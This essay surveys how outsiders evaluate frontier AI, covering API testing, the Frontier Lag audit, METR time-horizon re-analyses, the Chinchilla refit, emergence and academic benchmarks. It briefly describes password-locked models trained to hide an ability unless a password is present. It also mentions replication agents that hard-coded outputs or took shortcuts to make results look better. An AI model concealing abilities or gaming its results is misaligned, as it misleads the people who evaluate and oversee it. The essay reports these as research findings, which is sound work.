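Some evidence covers ordinary papers, not only those whose ideas survived. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. They measured each paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs in its largest reported configuration times the peak speed of one GPU. The median in 2025 was equal to four A100s.

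From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84–90% of the total GPU capability but received only 27–32% of the citations. That is somewhat more than the 20% or so expected if hardware made no difference, but far less than their share of GPU capability. About 14.5% of them were among the most cited tenth of papers, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, Chen's team found that a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 citation percentiles (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). With a different way of ranking citations across fields, the rise was 1.3 percentiles and not clearly different from zero.

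This result is encouraging for researchers with a few GPUs, but the study compares them with other conference authors, not with teams that train frontier systems. Only 38.5% of the papers stated both the type and number of their GPUs. Papers that tested models through an API could depend on enormous amounts of compute without reporting any. The study is also observational, so it can't show what would happen if a university bought more hardware.

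Citation counts measure how often other researchers mention a paper, for whatever reason. Researchers cite methods to criticise them or use them as baselines, and they can cite an idea for years before anyone tests it on a large model. Kaplan's scaling law was influential even though it was wrong about how to divide a training budget between model size and data.

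## What can outsiders establish by testing released models?

Researchers who test a released frontier model through its API are studying the system itself rather than a smaller model. They can therefore show that a behaviour exists and estimate how often it occurs under stated conditions. They can also set a lower bound on what the model can do, but not an upper bound, because someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of the same model.

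### How much a run of clean trials can show

Suppose a tester asks a model 300 legal questions and it never invents a court case. If the true rate of invention is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no invented cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, the chance of 300 clean answers is 0.2%, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the result. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which for 300 trials is 0.99%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

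Testers can easily conclude too much from the rule. If they write only 30 questions and ask each one ten times, the ten answers to a question will probably be much alike. In the worst case they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to almost 10%. The bound also applies only to the kind of question they sampled and to the model version and settings they tested. The model may still routinely invent cases when asked about tax law or when asked in Greek.

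Rare behaviours are expensive to rule out. To show that something happens less than once in a million answers, a tester needs three million trials in which it never happens, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. Even then, a service that answers a hundred million requests a day could produce the behaviour up to a hundred times a day.

### A weak set-up understates a model

A clean run of trials, or a low score, may also be due to poor elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Anyone testing these models without the password would have concluded that they lacked the ability. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password to see how much of the hidden ability came back. Outsiders can fine-tune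 only open-weight models or those whose developers sell fine-tuning. Few cases this clear are known to have arisen naturally, so it is hard to say how often ordinary testers miss something.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities. Models learn quickly from the prompt, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a tester may then credit a model with an ability that it picked up from a well-designed set-up. This matters more for claims about the model alone than for claims about a frontier system, which includes the tools and settings.

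*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) tries to estimate how much a poor set-up can lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It starts from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with its strongest reasoning setting and applies nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, no tools and a cheaper model. Multiplying the estimated effects together gives a score of 9.9%, about 12% of the original. This figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, because only three of the nine steps rest on SWE-bench Verified scores, and in all three the model changed along with the set-up. The step for reasoning, for example, compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4. But small losses add up, since nine steps that each lose 5% would leave only 63% of the score.

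### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor then asked how far published tests of language models lag behind the best model available. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 with words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in the title, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field, and the others included law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before they posted the paper.

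To compare models tested on different tasks, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between models' values are meaningful.

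For the 12,668 papers where they could make the comparison, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the most capable model in each paper trailed the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). How much this gap lowers a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ECI. If the best model scored 50%, a model 10.45 points behind would score about 10% on a benchmark with the slope Epoch AI gives for the ARC-AGI puzzles (0.21), and about 30% on one with a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI also reported, when the index was new, that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. On that conversion, the most capable model in the median paper could handle tasks about a quarter as long as the best available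 model could.

About one paper in six tested the best model available. The gap between the tested models and the best ones grew by 4.07 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so the tested models improved about two thirds as fast. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points in 2023, when many papers tested GPT-3.5 although GPT-4 was already out, 2.21 in 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 on.

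### How large is the gap really?

Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a date for their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. They also assumed that "ChatGPT" without a version meant GPT-3.5. Their results differ a great deal under other assumptions and for some groups of papers.

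| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Tests ran on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests ran a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a test date (746) | 3.52 |
| Leave out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Journal articles | 12.63 |
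| Preprints on the server arXiv | 2.91 |

The gap is positive in every row, but the headline figure is probably too high. It assumes that tests were run 180 days before publication. That is roughly the median time between submission and publication, so it leaves out the time between testing and submission. For journal articles, this makes the assumed test date too late and the gap too large. For preprints posted soon after testing, the error goes the other way. The 746 papers that give a test date have a median gap of 3.52, close to the 3.83 that results from assuming a full year, but researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to choose recent models. Applying the 180-day rule to those papers and comparing the result with their real gap would help separate the two explanations.

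Guessing which model "ChatGPT" refers to also inflates the gap. The full text named the model in 189 of these papers, and it was more capable than the assumed one in 119 cases and equally capable in the other 70. Correcting only these 189 papers left the overall median unchanged, but many more could not be checked.

Other weaknesses matter less. Two people who coded a sample by hand agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. That was below the threshold in the registered plan, which required the team to stop and revalidate. The team instead adopted a mechanical rule for choosing the main model and carried on, as it discloses. Other ways of choosing gave medians between about 10 and 14. The search also found only an estimated 60% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas the team checked.

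### Claims about "AI" in general

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model it was. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). DeepSeek's model missed about a quarter of such abstracts, so they corrected its count using 231 papers that people had also coded. With only one coder, the estimate would have been 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The odds of a general conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. Bowman had noticed the same habit in a handful of papers from 2021, and it seems to have become more common since.

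Readers often can't find the missing detail in the methods section. Only 21.2% of full texts on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. In 8.9% of the papers where the team expected a human comparison, the model was at least 12 points behind, the set-up was weak or undisclosed, and the abstract generalised about AI without any comparison with people.

The audit found no evidence that papers reach pessimistic conclusions because they test worse models. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in those with positive ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

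Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They repeated none of the tests, so they don't know whether a newer model or a better set-up would change any particular result. If a paper found GPT-4 unreliable at reading heart traces, later models may share that weakness, and only a new test can settle whether they do. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the literature is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but it provides no evidence that any one paper is wrong about the model it tested.

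### Cost, delay and access

The audit leaves open why researchers test older models. The suggested causes are the cost of queries, slow publication, and lack of access.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on cost. The MIT team combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the price of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. The second range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

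These two trends predict how quickly a group with a fixed budget would fall behind. Let r be the yearly factor by which frontier prices rise and f the factor by which the price of a fixed score falls. A group that could just afford the best model a year ago can now afford one as good as the frontier was

ln r / (ln r + ln f) years ago.

With the mildest figures (r = 3, f = 10) that is about four months, and with the harshest (r = 18, f = 5) it is nearly eight. At 12.5 ECI points a year, the group would fall 4 to 8 points further behind each year. The audit's 4.07 is at the bottom of that range, so rising costs could explain all of the growth in the gap.

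That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that groups spend as much as they can, and many tests cost almost nothing. Among the models that ever offered the best score for their price, the median cost of one run through GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was about eight cents. Cost can't explain why 207 papers from 2025 and early 2026 still named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 as their most capable model, since better models were available for less. Cost is a more plausible explanation in tests of agents, which work through long tasks with tools. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI. Gundlach's team notes that such costs burden small academic groups, particularly if they want to compare several models.

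Slow review can't fully explain the gap either, because the audit measures it at the time of testing, not publication, and still finds one among papers with known test dates. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, reach a similar conclusion from 11,628 medical records. Between 2023 and 2026, the time from the release of a study's newest model to the study's publication grew from about four months to a year and a half. Randomised trials used models more than a year older than other studies did, but among studies of models still under development, the type of study made no difference. The team therefore attributes the gap more to the choice of model than to the time research takes.

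There is little direct evidence about access. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research groups that can't afford API access use whatever is free, which would fit the many papers that identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT". They recommend that funders pay for API access but don't estimate how much this would help.

### Models that change or disappear

Outsiders may be unable to repeat even a careful test of a current model, because providers can change its weights, safety rules or serving software without changing the name customers use to call it (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Probing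 Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI's models for 18 months on predictions about materials. When OpenAI changed an endpoint (the address through which customers reach a model) in November 2024, the size of the prediction errors shifted sharply within a day.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages from two periods. They then shuffled the responses between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produced an equally large difference. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.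 At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint.

The team found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 were on endpoints for open-weight models, probably because most of the endpoints it could monitor belonged to companies that host such models. Only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace return the probabilities. The method also can't identify what changed or whether the change would affect any test score.

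Companies also withdraw models, after which nobody can replicate research on them, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out about the original GPT-3 models. Even among the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues sampled, 62% had evaluated a discontinued family of models. A record of a withdrawn model's behaviour can still show that the behaviour occurred, but nobody can draw a new sample to check an estimate of how often it did.

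Researchers can avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight model and keeping a copy. But open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months to a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach's team cites.

### What a lasting measurement reports

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test language models. The table groups its main items and fills them in for the invented crossword test of model M.

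| What to report | What the checklist covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact identifier, provider, means of access | M, version of 14 August 2026, through the developer's API |
| Date | Period of testing | 3 to 9 September 2026 |
| Settings | Reasoning mode and effort, prompting, sampling, number of runs | Reasoning on, high effort, one fixed prompt, one attempt per puzzle |
| Tools | Tools, retrieval, agent software | None, and no web search |
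| Scope | Kind of claim, comparison, match between evidence and conclusion | This version solved 120 of 400 newspaper cryptics drawn at random, with no human solvers for comparison |

The checklist calls for journals to reject papers that omit the model version, the kind of capability claim, or the reasoning mode. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The test date is not required, which is odd because much of the uncertainty in the same team's audit comes from missing dates. A separate specification for the checklist requires both the date and the version, and the team has yet to reconcile the two rules. Nobody has tested whether the checklist improves published work.

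None of the checklist's item titles covers keeping the model's raw answers. Researchers should publish those answers too, because they are the only part of the experiment others can still examine after a company withdraws the model.

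## What can outsiders establish by re-analysing published frontier results?

If the team behind an expensive experiment publishes its raw results, anyone can re-analyse them on a laptop. A re-analysis can show whether the published numbers support the published conclusion, but not how a model behaves on anything the team didn't test. Outsiders have re-analysed the results behind the best-known chart of AI progress, Hoffmann's scaling law, and the claim that large models suddenly acquire new abilities.

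### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Researchers and investors follow its chart, which The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls an obsession.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The task set behind the chart since January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If it has no usable human times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

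P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with an h of two hours and a β of 0.8 should solve 64% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

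### The correction of March 2026

METR's software was supposed to choose the horizon h and slope β that made the observed results most probable. Until 3 March 2026 it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve too shallow. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so few results beyond its horizon constrain the curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

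Alexander Barry then tested other choices in a note for METR (2026), using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When he changed the data so that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, although its record had improved. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and without those failures it could be steeper.

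Opus 4.6's horizon also dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when Barry left out the tasks METR had made public, because the model did unusually well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the estimate by 25–40%, though Barry is very unsure of that figure. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

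### A better fit to the same data

METR publishes its analysis code and the result of every attempt, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did so with the 228 tasks and 26 models in their 2026 paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces, and required only that it keep rising. They also used item-response theory, the method from educational testing behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate each task's difficulty for AI separately from its human time. The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, human time is a poor guide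 to how hard a task is for a model, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The new fits beat the old one on all 12 measures of prediction error, even though the old one used a variant of METR's formula that Barry had found to predict better than the official version. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

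Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their plot of each model's estimated ability, once rescaled, was almost identical to METR's chart of horizons. METR therefore seems to have tracked ability well, but its conversion of ability into human minutes is misleading between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, which METR's formula would not detect.

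They also found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent draws from METR's curve. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than their number suggests.

### Re-analyses that disagree

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of trend to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows when each trend reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person a month, and on tasks that would take 125 years, a length some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

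| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth shape, which levels off, almost never reaches that point. Using METR's data to support a date therefore also means choosing a shape, and the data give little reason to prefer one over the others.

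Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, is less secure. In the comments, METR's side said he had misdescribed its method, and he accepted that he had got part of it wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Barry's note likewise found that most reasonable alternatives lengthen the 80% horizon.

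Other re-analyses measure a different quantity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Because the two horizons are defined differently, the faster doubling does not show that METR's estimate is wrong.

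Outsiders have learned as much by counting METR's tasks as by refitting its curves. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier moved that year. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, checked 35 of the 46 task families in one part of the original set and found 11 with public solutions and ten more with public tasks, which models might have seen in training. For the newer set, Barry found that leaving out public tasks usually changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%, with Opus 4.6 the main exception. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but had human times for only five of them.

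### What the curves cannot show

Some analysts have used METR's curves to study how the hazard, the risk that a model makes a fatal mistake per minute of human work, changes during a task. Success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict, so the philosopher Toby Ord concluded in February 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* showed that the curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and that a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It solves 50% of one-hour tasks (the average of 90% and 10%) and 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). The risk of failure seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second,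 but it is constant within every task. It seems to fall because the model fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, so the tasks that reach the second hour are mostly easy.

Repeated attempts can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the chance that a model solves a one-hour task twice in a row is 41%, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. Zhao proves that the two rates match whenever the hazard is constant, if the attempts are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. If the hazard rises during a task, the model solves a one-hour task twice in a row more often than it solves a two-hour task.

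Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model whose confidence interval clearly indicated a declining hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the intervals pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the intervals for nine of ten models did so in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed. The assumptions can't be verified from these data, and neither can whether mistakes accumulate during a task or long tasks are simply harder for AI than their human times suggest. A university group could settle that last question by testing the same task at several lengths through an API.

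### Hoffmann's law, recovered from a figure

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind used three methods to work out how to divide compute between model size and training text. Two gave exponents for model size close to one half. The third, which fitted the formula L(p, d), gave 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

The team did not publish the losses of its runs, but one figure showed many of the runs as coloured dots. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered each model's size and amount of training text from the dots' positions, and its loss from their colours. They refitted the formula to this partial reconstruction and found that the published constants did not fit the data well.

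The interval was also implausibly narrow. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and Besiroglu's team calculated that one this narrow would need more than 600,000 runs. Hoffmann's team probably used fewer than 500, so the interval was too narrow by a factor of about 35 (the square root of 600,000/500).

The refit gave an exponent of about 0.51, which agrees with the other two methods. This small difference from Hoffmann's fit matters for a large model. With Hoffmann's constants, the best model to train with Chinchilla's compute would have had about 41 billion parameters and 59 training tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, it would have had about 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, almost exactly what DeepMind built. Rounding also matters, since the exponents as printed in Hoffmann's paper, to two decimal places,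 give more than 90 tokens per parameter.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on Hoffmann's paper, publicly accepted the criticism. He explained that the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the fitting software's stopping rule ended the fit too early. Outsiders had found a flaw in a leading laboratory's analysis, and fixing it strengthened the paper's main advice.

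### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from published results. For example, GPT-3 could hardly do simple arithmetic until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when its scores jumped. Four H100s can do that much computation in about 150 days, so a university group that stopped just short of it would have missed the jump.

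The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
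| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

If an answer of many tokens counts as correct only when every token is right, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 95% will seem to make no progress for a while and then improve quickly. A short test exaggerates this effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will probably score zero on 100 questions.

The Stanford team tested this explanation by querying the GPT-3 family through OpenAI's API. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, the team found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. BIG-Bench also included published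 outputs from Google's LaMDA models, which the public could not query. When the team rescored these outputs with a measure that uses the models' probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

Wei replied that people who ask for a sum want the right answer and don't care how close a wrong one was. The 2022 paper had also noted that loss improved steadily on some of these tasks while accuracy stayed near chance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, mainly from Tsinghua University, reported that some abilities stay at chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the score gives partial credit. If that is right, scoring explains many of the jumps but not all.

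The Stanford paper is good evidence that a model's score can jump without a similar jump in what the model has learned. But calling emergent abilities a possible "mirage", as its title does, can lead readers to conclude too much. A user who needs exact answers will still find that one model is useless and a slightly larger one works. To predict when that will happen, a developer has to forecast the accuracy per token, and a small error in that forecast becomes a large error in the predicted score.

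### What had to be public, and what changed

All three re-analyses depended on data that the original teams had released, sometimes unintentionally. METR published every attempt, BIG-Bench published model outputs, and Hoffmann's figure was precise enough to read values from. Li's team had no such data when it tried to refit Kaplan's law, and it got absurd results. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders can refit its curves but can't judge most of the tasks. Moss could not properly model the noise in human completion times because he had only one average per task.

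Outsiders can also use company data to check other people's charts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because it had not released equally detailed figures.

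The re-analyses have had modest practical effects. Nguyen and Fithian's refit, for example, hardly changes METR's horizons for the newest models. A more important problem was that the tasks had become too easy for the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

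The corrected scaling law probably changed little for developers, who often train small models on far more text than either version recommends because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The correction matters more to researchers who reuse the law's constants, as Pearce and Song did when they tried both sets. The argument about emergence has helped researchers choose how to score models. Heineman's team, for instance, learned more from small models by scoring the probability of the correct answer.

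### AI agents as replicators

Re-analysis takes skilled labour and very little compute, so AI agents should make it cheaper. They already do some of the work. Zhao says that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

A replication repeats the experiment itself. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science, blanked out individual results figures, and asked agents to reproduce each figure by running experiments. They trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 242 of the resulting 310 tasks. Faraday plans the work and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write code.

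On the 68 tasks held back from training, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. It won 60% of these tasks, and 73% of those on machine learning, the field it had trained on. Falck's team reports that Faraday was also less likely than the other agents to hard-code outputs or take shortcuts that made its results look better.

GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, using a marking scheme written by Claude Opus 4.7. Human experts preferred Faraday's work too, but only in comparisons where the automatic judge had put it ahead. The team discusses the possibility that the models saw the missing figures in training, since the papers are famous. The results are better evidence that training improves an agent's experimental habits than that its replications are reliable.

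Most of these replications are also much smaller than the original experiments. Each agent had an hour on one seventh of an H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100. At 40% utilisation that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what the university group with four H100s could do in 150 days. If the original experiment didn't fit, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version, which has all the problems of small experiments. Agents save the labour of writing and debugging code, but they don't reduce the compute needed for a full-scale repeat. The same four H100s would need about 12 years to repeat Chinchilla's training run, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

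Agents also seem to be weaker at scientific judgement than at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two NeurIPS projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but METR's November update suggests a similar pattern. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

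## Do benchmarks built by academics steer frontier development?

Some researchers hope to influence frontier systems by writing benchmarks. A small group publishes a test, companies report their scores on it when they launch models, and engineers then work to raise their scores. Writing a test takes expert time but little compute, so a dozen people could in principle redirect work that costs billions of dollars.

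Settling this causal question would require knowing what engineers would have worked on without the benchmarks, which nobody can observe. There is good evidence about which benchmarks companies report and who wrote them, but much weaker evidence about how companies respond to them.

### Which tests appear at launches

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 benchmarks in 11 leading developers' announcements of 139 models in 2025. The most popular was the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Most benchmarks were far less popular, and 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so even when one company adopts an academic test, its competitors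 usually don't.

Baack and colleagues also recorded where the authors of these benchmarks worked. The rest of the authors were mostly at nonprofits.

| Benchmarks in the announcements of | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| Western developers, all benchmarks | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Western developers, benchmarks from 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers, all benchmarks | 42.6% | 42.8% |
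| Chinese developers, benchmarks from 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Academics therefore still write a large share of the tests, but companies seem to be taking over, at least in the West. This trend is less certain than it looks in the table, because the data cover only one year of announcements. A company can report its own test as soon as it is ready, while an outside test needs time to spread, so the newest tests might have a larger share of company authors in any year. The percentages also count authors rather than benchmarks, so a test with fifty authors counts ten times as much as one with five. Company influence is clearer in the 36 tests that developers had helped to write and on which they reported their own models. OpenAI alone reported ten tests of its own.

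Developers seem to report most scores accurately. Epoch AI compared their published GPQA scores with its own runs and found that systematic overestimation was rare. But that comparison covered only one benchmark, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside evaluators often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

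### SWE-bench, from Princeton to OpenAI

SWE-bench is the best case for academic influence. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton published it in October 2023, with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page on a site that tracks leaderboards. Each problem is a reported fault that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the fault itself. Two sets of tests that the model can't see then check its changes. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

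Five months later the start-up Cognition used SWE-bench, a test written at a university, to promote the launch of Devin, its AI agent for programming. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). Cognition chose the test partly because it uses real code and software can check whether a solution works.

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. This version became a standard part of model launches, and OpenAI also used it to track dangerous capabilities. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, later wrote that progress in coding agents had come largely from progress in evaluations. He pointed to scores that rose from 13% to over 75% after two years of reinforcement learning. Yan worked on coding agents himself,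 but his account doesn't show what would have happened without the benchmark. Coding agents are very profitable, so companies would probably have built them anyway, perhaps with other measures of success.

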